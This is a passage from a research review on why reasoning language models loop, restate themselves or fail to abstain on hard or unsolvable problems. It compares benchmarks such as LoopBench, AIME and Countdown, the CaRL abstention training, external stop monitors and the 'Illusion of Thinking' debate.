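Duan and colleagues built LoopBench (January 2026), a benchmark of 700 problems that they expected to cause loops. They used GPT-5 to generate the problems, 100 for each of seven tasks. Three of the tasks are long calculations, often to hundreds of decimal places: square roots, long division and Newton's method. The other four are the Tower of Hanoi, puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, path planning on a grid, and deduction puzzles about what a group of logicians know. They also used a system instruction to tell the model being tested to show every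 digit and step.

That instruction can make a task enormous. One sample problem asks for the moves that transfer 20 disks in the Tower of Hanoi, and a full list would have 1,048,575 entries. (The problem also accepts a clear description of the pattern.)

Two of the seven sample problems in the paper have no solution. One asks for a path through a four-dimensional grid from (0, 0, 0, 0) to (9, 9, 9, 9). Each move changes one coordinate by 1, and the path must avoid every point whose coordinates add up to a multiple of 3, apart from the start and the goal. The sum has to go from 0 to 36 in steps of 1, so every path must pass through a forbidden point where the sum is 3.

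The other involves sixteen perfectly rational logicians in a 4 × 4 grid. Each sees the other numbers in their row and knows that the row adds up to 50, so each could find their own number immediately by subtraction. Yet in the puzzle, nobody knows their number for 35 rounds. The solver must give the unique grid and explain how one logician finally works out their number.

When a model keeps running into a contradiction in one of these problems, the contradiction is real. The model should report it and stop, so looping is still a failure, but a different one from getting stuck on a hard problem that has an answer. Nothing in the paper suggests that these problems were meant to be impossible, and it isn't known how many of the other 693 have the same flaw.

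The rule for counting numerical loops can also flag a correct answer. Duan and colleagues count a loop when a group of digits repeats consecutively for more than 500 tokens in total, on the grounds that no problem requires more than 500 digits. But one of the samples asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros, and a model that writes it with one digit per token would count as looping. Statement loops have a separate rule, based on how many times a block of sentences recurs.

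The team ran the open models at three settings, all with a repetition penalty of 1.1, and the closed models at their providers' default settings. The table shows results for the middle setting, which uses a temperature of 0.6, top-p sampling at p = 0.9, and only the 15 most probable tokens.

| Model | Type | Numerical loops | Statement loops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | reasoning | 17.1% | 44.9% | 62.0% |
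| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | reasoning | 19.1% | 37.1% | 56.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | reasoning | 14.0% | 36.0% | 50.0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | reasoning | 27.8% | 13.4% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | reasoning | 26.4% | 4.3% | 30.7% |
| QwQ-32B | reasoning | 24.3% | 5.8% | 30.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | reasoning | 18.9% | 10.4% | 29.3% |
| gpt-oss-20B | reasoning | 13.7% | 8.7% | 22.4% |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | reasoning | 9.1% | 6.3% | 15.4% |
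| Qwen3-8B-base | base | 20.6% | 1.7% | 22.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | instruction-tuned | 24.8% | 0.6% | 25.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | instruction-tuned | 17.9% | 2.9% | 20.8% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | run through an API, reasoning on | 18.6% | 4.9% | 23.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | closed, reasoning on | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | closed, reasoning on | 4.4% | 0.3% | 4.7% |

How often a model loops depends heavily on the problems it is given. At the same settings, no model looped on more than 10% of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, or on more than 7.5% of 200 questions from SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions across many subjects. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B looped on about 7% of the SuperGPQA questions but 56% of the LoopBench problems, so its LoopBench rate is a poor guide to how often it would loop on a typical request.

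Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 looped least, and nearly all of their loops were numerical. With reasoning off, their rates were only about two points higher. Google and Anthropic show users a summary of the reasoning trace instead of the full text, so the count could miss loops in the hidden text. These models date from 2025, and their successors may behave quite differently.

### Whether larger models loop less

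Duan and colleagues find no significant correlation between looping and model size. They conclude that loops come from the way models generate text rather than from limited capacity. Pipis and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite from their AIME results.

Pooling all the LoopBench models hides patterns within each family. Duan and colleagues cite R1-0528-Qwen3-8B as an unusually stable small model, but it differs from the other R1-distilled models in its teacher and base model as well as in size. The next table compares models within two families, with the rates in each cell listed from the smallest model to the largest.

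| Family and type of loop | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.6 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, 14B, 32B: all loops | 92%, 76%, 67% | 62%, 56%, 50% | 19%, 15%, 14% |
| Qwen3 8B, 14B, 32B: numerical loops | 25%, 30%, 33% | 19%, 22%, 26% | 9%, 13%, 18% |
| Qwen3 8B, 14B, 32B: statement loops | 10%, 7%, 8% | 10%, 5%, 4% | 2%, 1%, 1% |

The R1-distilled models loop less as they get larger, at every setting. In the Qwen3 family, statement loops mostly become rarer with size, while numerical loops become more common. At temperature 0.6 these trends nearly cancel, so the total changes little as size increases, going from 29% to 27% to 31%.

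This explains much of the disagreement. AIME problems rarely cause numerical loops, and at temperature 0.6 none of the models had more than one on AIME 2025. The loops Pipis and colleagues found on AIME were therefore probably mostly the kind that becomes rarer as models get larger. LoopBench contains 300 long calculations, so numerical loops have many more chances to occur.

It isn't clear why larger Qwen3 models produce more numerical loops. They may follow more closely the instruction to write out every digit, while smaller models stop sooner or make a mistake that breaks the pattern. Larger models might also write out more correct answers that are repetitive, like the 700 zeros, in which case some of the increase isn't failure. Checking the flagged answers for correctness would help settle this.

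Training can matter more than size. Among the three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters in the LoopBench table, the R1-distilled model has a statement-loop rate of 36%, compared with 6% for QwQ-32B and 4% for Qwen3-32B. But R1-0528-Qwen3-8B is also distilled and loops about half as often as Qwen3-8B, so the 36% rate doesn't show that distillation always causes loops.

Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026) provide a third count in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, which treats reasoning as a search in which a model tries an approach, finds a mistake and goes back. Their theory assumes that a model will not resume from a line of reasoning it has already identified as wrong. To see how often real models do this, they counted the failed traces on AIME 2025 problems that repeatedly resumed from such a line.

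| Model | Greedy decoding | Top-p sampling |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 83% | 48% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 52% | 38% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 44% | 28% |

This definition covers cases that a rule for exact repetition misses, such as the divisibility-by-22 trace, but it leaves out loops that don't return to a rejected idea. The rates are shares of failed traces, not of all traces, so they can't be compared directly with those of Pipis and colleagues. For example, suppose a small model fails on 80% of problems and loops in 83% of those failures, while a larger one fails on 50% and loops in 44% of them. Failed traces that loop would then make up 66% and 22% of all traces. The difference between the models is larger than the table suggests because the larger model also fails less often.

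Random sampling seems to be better at preventing verbatim repetition than at preventing a model from returning to reasoning it has rejected. Pipis and colleagues found that verbatim loops mostly disappeared at higher temperatures, but Wolf and colleagues found that, under top-p sampling, even the largest model returned to rejected reasoning in more than a quarter of its failed traces.

Decoding settings and counting rules also affect the AIME rates. Six reasoning models appear in both of the larger studies, so they can be compared on similar problems.

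| Model | Pipis and colleagues: AIME 2024 and 2025, temperature 0, no penalty | Duan and colleagues: AIME 2025, temperature 0.1, penalty 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% | 17% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% | 17% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% | 17% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% | 10% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% | 0% |

The five models that looped in both studies did so about three or four times as often in the first. The repetition penalty probably explains part of the difference, since it makes exact copying less likely. The studies also define a loop differently, and a temperature of 0.1 leaves a little randomness that greedy decoding lacks. With only 30 problems, a rate of 17% is five loops and 10% is three. These counts are too small to rank the models, although QwQ-32B loops least in both studies.

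### Instruction-tuned models

Pipis and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models on AIME and found that some, including Phi-4, barely looped. Phi-4-reasoning, which Microsoft built from Phi-4, looped in 43% of greedy responses. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct did loop, but less than the corresponding reasoning models.

The lower threshold for instruction-tuned models, 10 repeats instead of 20, makes this result more convincing because it counts more of their responses as loops. The token limits make it less convincing, since Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct could write only 3,000 tokens and a cycle of more than 300 tokens could never reach 10 copies. A model that stops after a short answer also has less opportunity to start repeating itself. That helps its users, but it doesn't mean the model would avoid loops in longer responses.

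LoopBench requires long answers, and the instruction-tuned models looped frequently on it. At temperature 0.6, the five that Duan and colleagues tested had numerical loops on 18–25% of problems, compared with 9–30% for the reasoning models. At temperature 0.1, the three Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned models looped on 51–53% of problems, more than QwQ-32B or any of the Qwen3 reasoning models. Almost all of these loops were numerical. The 7-billion-parameter model had numerical loops on about 360 problems. The benchmark has only 300 calculations, so at least 60 of these loops must have occurred in the puzzles.

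Statement loops are a different matter. At temperature 0.6, they occurred on 0–3% of problems for the instruction-tuned models and 4–45% for the reasoning models. Differences in training data, size and model family could contribute to this gap, but Duan and colleagues also tested six providers' models with reasoning turned on and off, which removes some of those differences. (For DeepSeek, this meant comparing its reasoning and chat endpoints.)

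| Provider's model | Statement loops, reasoning off | Statement loops, reasoning on | All loops, off | All loops, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 0.3% | 1.1% | 16.7% | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek | 0.6% | 1.3% | 8.3% | 12.3% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.3% | 1.1% | 16.3% | 15.1% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 1.4% | 4.9% | 20.8% | 23.4% |

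Statement loops were more common with reasoning on in all six cases. The increase was only two problems out of 700 for Gemini and Claude, so the consistent direction is stronger evidence than any single row. Total loops fell in four cases and rose in two. Instruction-tuned models therefore do get stuck repeating digits in long calculations, but endlessly repeating sentences such as "But wait, maybe I misread the problem" is mostly a failure of reasoning models.

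### Ordinary arithmetic

In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) tested 53 models on 14 simple tasks, such as adding numbers, sorting a list and finding a median. They annotated about 5,000 responses by hand, from 12 reasoning models and 12 standard ones, and labelled each long trace with its main pattern. Failures to stop made up less than 2% of traces. The table shows the four most relevant labels and omits a fifth, for irrelevant exploration.

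| Model family | Failure to stop | Redundant checking | Self-contradiction | Useful steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 8% | 35% | 14% | 24% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3% | 41% | 18% | 16% |
| Qwen3 | 2% | 38% | 22% | 20% |
| o3 and o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 34% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 1% | 19% | 26% | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 21% | 31% | 38% |
| Phi-4 | 0% | 6% | 3% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5, instruction-tuned | 0% | 8% | 4% | 85% |
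| Llama 3, instruction-tuned | 0% | 9% | 5% | 82% |

In one case, Qwen3-4B had to find the most common number in the list 5, 5, 5, 7, 7, 9. It counted each number correctly, then wrote the letter "n" more than 900 times in a row. The model had already solved this trivial problem, so difficulty can't explain the loop. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the model was poorly calibrated about when to produce its end-of-sequence token.

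Redundant checking was far more common than endless looping. Phi-4 used 272 tokens to add eight two-digit numbers. Phi-4-reasoning used 4,837 to reach the same answer, because it verified each addition, repeated the whole chain and then added the numbers again in different groups. Across all 14 tasks, Phi-4-reasoning averaged 6,066 tokens and 72% accuracy, compared with 379 tokens and 79% for Phi-4. A service that ran Phi-4-reasoning on problems like these would waste many more tokens on unnecessary checks than on endless loops.

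"Self-contradiction" covers traces in which a model expresses doubt about its own results and revisits them. In one example, o3-mini correctly identifies 89 as the largest of five numbers, expresses doubt that it is, checks it against the others and starts over before eventually answering 89. Some of these traces would count as restatement as this report defines it, so the column for failures to stop doesn't include all the repetition.

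The percentages are rough. Srivastava and colleagues put useful steps at about 11% of traces in their main text, but no family in their table is below 16%, so the two figures can't describe the same set of traces. The rows for OpenAI's models may also be less reliable, because OpenAI doesn't release the full reasoning traces and the annotators would have had to rely on the text they could see. Even so, the contrast with harder tests is large. Phi-4-reasoning failed to stop in 3% of these long traces, but it looped on 41% of LoopBench at temperature 0.6 and 43% of AIME responses under greedy decoding.

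### Reasoning in other languages

Most reasoning models learn from English traces, and they can repeat themselves more when they reason in another language. *Crosslingual On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026) describes repetition as a common failure in multilingual reasoning, particularly in languages with little training text. The paper tracks the share of repeated 4-grams in traces from Qwen3-1.7B and reports that its training method kept this share below the original model's throughout training.

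Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Multilingual Bridges*, measured repetition across six benchmarks covering 60 languages. They made Qwen3.5-4B, a small reasoning model, reason in the language of the prompt by starting its trace with a translation of "Here's a thinking process to solve the problem:". The average repetition score, the share of 4-grams that repeat earlier ones, was above 0.6 on a benchmark of instructions with detailed requirements and above 0.4 on open-ended writing tasks. The researchers read some of the traces and confirmed that many were stuck in loops.

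These scores measure how much of the text is repeated, not how many traces loop. An average of 0.6 could come from moderate repetition in every trace or from severe loops in somewhat more than half of them. The team averaged the score over windows of 1,024 tokens, which prevents very long traces from scoring higher because of their length, but length can still affect the scores of short traces. The team's model, Tiny Aya L2-Thinker, scored much lower than Qwen3.5-4B, but it used fewer than 2,000 tokens on average, so some of its traces were probably too short to fill a window.

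The forced opening may itself cause some of the repetition. On the open-ended writing tasks, Qwen3.5-4B scored 90.8 out of 100 for English prompts when it began its own trace. When the opening was supplied in English, the score fell to 57.3, although the model would have reasoned in English anyway. Mofakhami and colleagues point out that a supplied opening can push a model away from the text it would normally write. A fair estimate of the language's effect would compare repetition in English and in other languages with the same forced opening.

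Accuracy also suffered most in languages with the least training text. When languages were grouped by the amount of web text available, Qwen3.5-4B was slightly more accurate than Tiny Aya L2-Thinker in the best-resourced group and more than 25 points less accurate in the worst-resourced one. Its traces were also longer in the worst-resourced group. This fits the pattern on AIME, where models loop more on problems that are hard for them, but longer traces don't necessarily contain loops.

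### Loops in everyday use

None of these tests uses a sample of the requests people send. Tests with greedy decoding probably overstate how often users of open reasoning models see loops, because most developers advise against that setting. Pipis and colleagues note that the developers of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B recommend, on the models' download pages, a temperature high enough to avoid looping. The developers therefore knew about the problem when they released the models.

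Among these studies, the test closest to ordinary use is by Duan and colleagues, who sent exam questions to the six providers' models at default settings. They ran the models with reasoning on and off, for a total of twelve configurations answering 230 questions each. If each question got one answer, the published rates amount to four loops in 2,760 answers, or about 0.14%. Three of the four came from MiMo-V2-Flash. Exam questions are much narrower than everyday requests, which include long documents, lists and code. Lazaridis and colleagues found many loops in Gemma 4 by asking for long factual lists, which are ordinary requests but don't appear in exams.

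Individual reports from users and developers can fill some of these gaps. A saved transcript can prove that a particular product looped on a particular request, and it may reveal a trigger that no benchmark covers. If the report includes the exact prompt and settings, other people can try to reproduce the loop. Duan and colleagues collected their examples partly in this way, using companies' websites and APIs as well as models on their own machines.

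User reports of loops can't show how common they are, because people post the failures and not the normal answers. A service that handled 10 million requests a day and looped on one in 100,000 would produce 100 loops a day, enough for a steady stream of complaints. A model that looped on one request in 50 would produce the same number from only 5,000 requests. The posts about the two might look identical, although the second would be 2,000 times as likely to loop on a given request.

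The cause is often uncertain as well. A user may not know the temperature, the token limit or the exact version of the model, and a fault in the software that runs the model can also produce repeated text. Providers can hide loops by cutting off a response or retrying it before the user sees anything. They can best measure the real rate, since their logs include successful requests as well as failures.

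## What models do when a problem is beyond them

A model that can't solve a problem can loop, argue for a wrong answer, propose new attempts until it reaches the token limit, give a short reply, or abstain (decline to answer or say that it can't solve the problem). Models rarely abstain on hard problems unless trained or prompted to. In most studies that compare these outcomes, they give wrong answers rather than abstaining or looping.

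### Wrong answers and endless attempts

*Knowing When to Quit* measures how often models abstain or answer wrongly on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine a list of numbers using the four arithmetic operations to reach a target. The lists have three to eight numbers, and longer lists are harder. The paper tests five open reasoning models, from Qwen3-8B to DeepSeek-V3.2, at a temperature of 0.6. With an ordinary prompt, DeepSeek-V3.2 abstained in fewer than 1% of responses and the other four never did. Qwen3-8B was wrong on more than 65% of the eight-number puzzles.

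The paper calls the failed traces "futile reasoning" and sorts them into three patterns. Depending on puzzle difficulty, 57–68% are "specious reasoning", an argument that looks sound but contains a mistake. Another 30–40% are "endless generation", where the model keeps proposing attempts. The share that are "degenerate repetition", where the model repeats identical steps, falls from 13% to 2% as the puzzles get harder.

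In the specious example, the model has to make 17 from 8, 12, 74, 88, 74, 67, 10 and 6. It writes (67 − (8 × 6 + 12/6)) + (74 − 74) × (88 − 10), which equals 17 but uses the 6 twice. The model then lists the numbers it has used, counts eight and says the answer is correct. A similar expression, 88 − 67 − 12 + 8 + (74 − 74) × (10 + 6), equals 17 and uses each given number once.

The example of endless generation has a target of 168 and the numbers 58, 89, 15, 47, 37, 84, 86 and 70. The model is still trying sums when it hits a limit of 32,000 tokens. Subtracting 89 and 70 from the sum of the other six numbers gives 168. In this study, then, a puzzle is "beyond" a model if the model usually gets it wrong, though the puzzle may still have an easy solution.

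The patterns overlap. In the endless trace, the model returns to 84 × 2 and to 86 + 84 − 2, noting both times that it has already tried them. It is restating earlier work there, although the trace as a whole counts as new attempts. In the trace printed as degenerate repetition, the model ends more than 50 failed attempts by stating that an expression equals 275 when it equals 280, so that trace could have counted as specious. The figures of 2–13% are therefore probably too low for restatement in general.

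### Why the share of loops fell on harder puzzles

The fall in looping from 13% to 2% of failed traces may not contradict the AIME results, where most models looped more as the problems got harder, because failures become far more common as the lists get longer. If a model failed on 10% of three-number puzzles and 65% of eight-number ones, for example, loops would make up 1.3% of all its responses in both cases.

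Harder Countdown problems also give a model more combinations to try. Three numbers can be combined in 192 ways and eight numbers in about 280 billion, counting equivalent expressions separately. A model that misses the answer with three numbers soon runs out of new expressions, while with eight it can keep writing new ones until it reaches the limit. By contrast, a harder contest problem from the AIME often leaves a model with no obvious next step, and it goes back to the previous one.

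The models and settings also differ. The pattern on AIME comes largely from small distilled models under greedy decoding, while the Countdown tests used sampling and included Qwen3 models, which had few statement loops even on LoopBench. Running both groups of models on the same puzzles and reporting loops as a share of all responses would show how much each difference matters.

### Prompting and training models to abstain

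In the Countdown study, a prompt that encouraged the models to say when a puzzle was too hard had no effect on gpt-oss-120b. It made Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek-V3.2 abstain more often, but over 80% of futile attempts on the hardest puzzles still occurred.

One test examined whether Qwen3-32B abstained on the right puzzles. Several responses to each puzzle were sampled, and a puzzle counted as solvable if more than half were correct. The model answered an unsolvable puzzle in 20% of cases and abstained on a solvable one in 3.4%. As difficulty rose, the share of unsolvable puzzles on which it abstained fell from 100% to about 30%, while the share of solvable puzzles on which it abstained rose from 0 to 10%. The prompt therefore worked worst on the puzzles where it was most needed. Abstaining on those puzzles would also have saved tokens, since answers to unsolvable puzzles were two to three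 times as long as abstentions.

Training worked much better. Reinforcement learning usually gives a wrong answer and an abstention the same low reward, so the model loses nothing by guessing. The method in *Knowing When to Quit*, called CaRL, gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is $p$, the expected reward for answering is

$$p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$$

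which is above 0 only when $p$ is more than one half.

A reward can only strengthen responses that the model produces, and these models almost never abstain. CaRL therefore creates examples of abstention by replacing the final answer in a failed trace with an apology and a short summary of what the model tried. The edited trace gets a reward of 0 and the original gets −1, so the model learns from the contrast.

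The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. The wrong responses are whatever remains after subtracting the correct ones and the abstentions.

| Training | Countdown: correct | Countdown: abstained | Countdown: wrong | Sudoku: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 59.7% | 13.9% | 26.4% | 46.9% |
| Reinforcement learning for accuracy | 64.1% | 0.3% | 35.6% | 43.3% |
| CaRL's rewards without the edited traces | 62.7% | 0.5% | 36.8% | 44.6% |
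| Imitation of correct answers and abstentions | 59.1% | 35.2% | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| CaRL | 61.0% | 37.2% | 1.8% | 46.3% |

The original model abstained in 14% of responses in this comparison, probably because the prompt allowed it. On Sudoku, which was not part of the training, the model trained by imitation abstained on 95% of the puzzles and solved none, so it had learned to abstain but not when to do so. CaRL kept the original accuracy on Sudoku and raised abstention from 11% to 37%. With the larger Qwen3-14B, CaRL cut wrong Countdown responses from 29% to under 1% but lowered Sudoku accuracy by about six points.

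CaRL did less to shorten the traces. On eight-number puzzles, the trained 8B model still averaged 6,156 tokens, compared with 7,042 for the version trained without edited traces. This makes sense because the edited examples keep the whole failed attempt and change only the ending, so the model learns what to write after failing and only indirectly learns to stop sooner. The trained model used 16% fewer tokens than the original on AIME 2024 and 25% fewer on GPQA, and lost less than two points of accuracy.

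### Stopping a run from outside

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Before You Fail*, tested four smaller open models under greedy decoding, mainly on contest mathematics. They treated a question as beyond a model if the model got it wrong. None of the four abstained on any such question. The team then told the models in a system prompt that some problems might be too complex, and that they should admit this and outline an approach instead, but abstention stayed at zero.

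Two monitors that run alongside the model were more successful. One tracks phrases that express confidence, such as "I think that's it", and phrases that express doubt, such as "I might be wrong". If doubt dominates for long enough, a program stops the run and prompts the model for a short outline of an approach. The other monitor applies a linear classifier to the model's internal activity at the last token of the question, before any reasoning, to predict whether the model will fail. If it predicts failure, the program starts the response with a statement that the question is too hard.

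The first figure in each cell of the table is the share of failed questions on which the monitor triggered an abstention. The second is the share of questions the model would have answered correctly but abstained on.

| Model | System prompt | Monitoring the wording | Monitoring internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 0% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 98.9% / 1.2% |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 0% / 0% | 63.3% / 3.0% | 97.9% / 4.0% |
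| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 97.0% / 1.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 0% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 96.9% / 0% |

These figures describe the monitors, not the models, because a separate program makes the decision and directs what the model writes. The figures for wording also look too good, because elsewhere in the paper the same signal separates solved from unsolved questions with 82–89% accuracy, which is incompatible with catching every failure and never stopping a success. The classifier based on internal activity may partly be detecting how hard a question looks. When Zhang, Fu and colleagues trained and tested it on grade-school problems alone, its accuracy dropped from about 98% to 70–89%.

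Even so, the wording monitor cut R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's average on failed questions from 5,910 tokens to 1,043 when each model had its full token limit.

In the same test, when the researchers set a limit of 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, nearly all the failed attempts ran out of tokens, which the paper attributes to models struggling until the limit. With the full limits of 32,000 tokens or more, the models finished every failed attempt and gave a wrong answer. This is hard to reconcile with the frequent loops that Pipis and colleagues found in R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on AIME, also under greedy decoding. The questions may have differed, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

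It also includes a trace in which QwQ-32B clearly loops. In the AIME problem, a number is "b-eautiful" if it has two digits in base b and those digits add up to its square root, and the task is to find the smallest base with more than ten such numbers. The model correctly finds that base 121 has seven. It then repeatedly writes that the problem requires more than ten, that the answer may be 121 and that it isn't sure. The correct answer is 211. The model doesn't abstain, even though the repeated text includes the reason 121 is wrong.

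### Questions that nobody could answer

Some questions omit information that any model would need to answer them. For example, "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" can't be answered without the dog's weight. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected more than 35,000 unanswerable questions in *AbstentionBench*, including ones with missing details, false premises or no known answer. They made some by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems.

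To isolate the effect of reasoning training, the study compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they were built from: R1-Distill-Llama-70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen2.5 32B. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They did worse even on mathematics and science, the focus of their training, and often invented the missing details. In a separate series of models, released at successive training stages, abstention also fell after the final stage, reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

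When Kirichenko and colleagues raised the limit on s1.1's reasoning trace from 512 to 4,096 tokens, accuracy on answerable questions improved, but abstention stayed flat or fell. The result in the title of *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) fits this pattern.

A language model acting as judge found many more expressions of uncertainty when it read the traces as well as the final answers, but the answers were still definite. Some of that doubt is routine, particularly in s1.1, which learned to write "Wait" and criticise its own work. Counting doubt in the trace as abstention also flagged more answerable questions. Doubt in a trace therefore does not always mean that the model identified the problem and then ignored it.

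This benchmark can't show whether the models would have looped. The researchers cut each trace off at 4,000 tokens and forced an answer, so even a model stuck in a loop would have produced one. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) cites work in which reasoning models "overthink" unsolvable problems instead of checking whether they have enough information, so long traces, at least, are common on such questions.

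A system prompt did increase abstention here, in both reasoning and instruction-tuned models. This result probably differs from that of Zhang, Fu and colleagues because the questions were different. A prompt can describe how to recognize a missing detail or a false premise, and the model can check for it by reading the question. But the model may have to attempt a contest problem to find out whether it is too hard. The mixed results on Countdown suggest that the choice of model also matters.

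### Shorter traces on larger puzzles

When problems get too hard, reasoning models can write shorter traces instead of repeating themselves at greater length. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported this in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They gave models four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step, including the Tower of Hanoi, where the solver moves a stack of disks between pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The traces got longer as a puzzle grew, then began to shrink near the size at which accuracy fell to almost zero, although most were far below the 64,000-token limit. The decline was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini and weaker in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

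A shorter trace can still be repetitive. The researchers say Claude 3.7 Sonnet often fixated on an early wrong solution to the largest puzzles. But they recorded each distinct list of moves only once, so their data can't show how often the model returned to the same one.

The paper interprets the decline as a fundamental limit on how models scale their reasoning. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, attributes it to the design of the tests. A Tower of Hanoi with n disks needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each added disk roughly doubles the list of moves. According to the comment, some models had identified the pattern and deliberately cut the list short. It quotes one output, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". When Lawsen asked for a program to print the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct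 one in under 5,000 tokens. He acknowledges that he ran too few trials for firm statistics.

The token limit can't explain the failures. By Lawsen's own estimate of about ten tokens a move, the 255 moves for eight disks take about 2,550 tokens, and models were already failing at that size. In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues add that the first illegal move for eight disks typically comes around move 40 or 50, so the models were not just abbreviating a correct list. Giving them the algorithm didn't help. A model can evidently write the standard program for a puzzle and still be unable to carry out hundreds of its steps without a mistake.

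This evidence does not establish why the traces shrink. Lawsen observes that on large puzzles the models list the moves without writing out the intermediate positions. That would shorten the trace and make mistakes more likely, whether or not the model had in any sense detected that the puzzle was too hard.

The comment is right about another puzzle, River Crossing, in which pairs of people must cross in a small boat without breaking a rule about who may be left with whom. No solution exists for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, yet the original paper scored those cases as failures. A model that correctly said the puzzle was unsolvable would have received a zero, although Lawsen gives no example of a model saying this. The later version drops these cases and notes that models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

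Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model solved River Crossing with 100 pairs when the boat was big enough. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, which removed any reason to save space. The model still failed at about eight disks and above, and it still wrote less per request beyond that point. This suggests that long answers are not the whole problem.

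Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then had two copies of the model take turns on the same puzzle, each continuing from the other's moves. The single model had failed with short answers, but the copies wrote at length, and in most trials they moved disks back and forth indefinitely without breaking a rule or getting closer to the goal. The researchers suggest that the single model implicitly judged the task infeasible while the pair judged it solvable. A simpler explanation is that the dialogue format kept prompting for another move, with no natural place to stop. The experiment used one model and ten trials per puzzle size, which isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

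### Newer models

Tests from 2026 give conflicting results on whether traces get longer or shorter. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, on nine puzzles of adjustable size. Accuracy again dropped sharply past a certain size. The paper lists contradictory positions, broken rules, traces that end too early, and fluent but invalid solutions as the common failures, and does not mention loops among them.

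In *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) tested models on 113 mathematical problems, most of them unsolved when the team chose them. GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each found three new results, but most leading models scored under 10%. In the failed runs of DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, traces got shorter and the models switched strategy more often as the problems got harder, which is closer to "underthinking" than to looping. The format may also discourage models from abstaining, because every response has to be a Python function that returns a solution.

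*GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, found instead that token use rose roughly exponentially with difficulty in essentially every model. The two results are compatible if traces lengthen while a problem is within a model's reach and shrink once it is far beyond it, which is also the pattern Shojaee and colleagues found. The published curve in *GIM* averages over all the models, so it could hide a few whose traces had begun to shrink.

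Weaker models may hardly adjust how much they write to the difficulty of the task. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested ten models on interactive visual puzzles and found that the weaker ones wrote almost as much on easy tasks as on hard ones, while the stronger ones used more tokens on the hard ones. Models that wrote more on average tended to solve fewer tasks, with a correlation of −0.75.

### Which models restate instead of stopping

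The claim that models restate a problem rather than refuse or answer briefly has two parts, and the part about refusal is well supported for open reasoning models without special training, from 8 billion parameters up to DeepSeek-V3.2. There is less evidence for closed models, because the most recent one in these abstention tests is OpenAI's o1, from 2024. CaRL shows that training affects how often models abstain, so the lack of abstention reflects what developers have rewarded and could change from one release to the next.

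The claim that models mainly restate themselves when they cannot solve a problem best fits small distilled models, especially the R1-distilled family under greedy or nearly greedy decoding, where loops can be the most common outcome. With ordinary sampling, Qwen3, gpt-oss and DeepSeek-V3.2 are more likely to give a plausible wrong answer, and the next most likely outcome is a long series of attempts that is partly repetition. On large puzzles and research problems, strong models such as o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 often write less, contrary to the claim.

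## Theory and small-scale experiments on why a model restates

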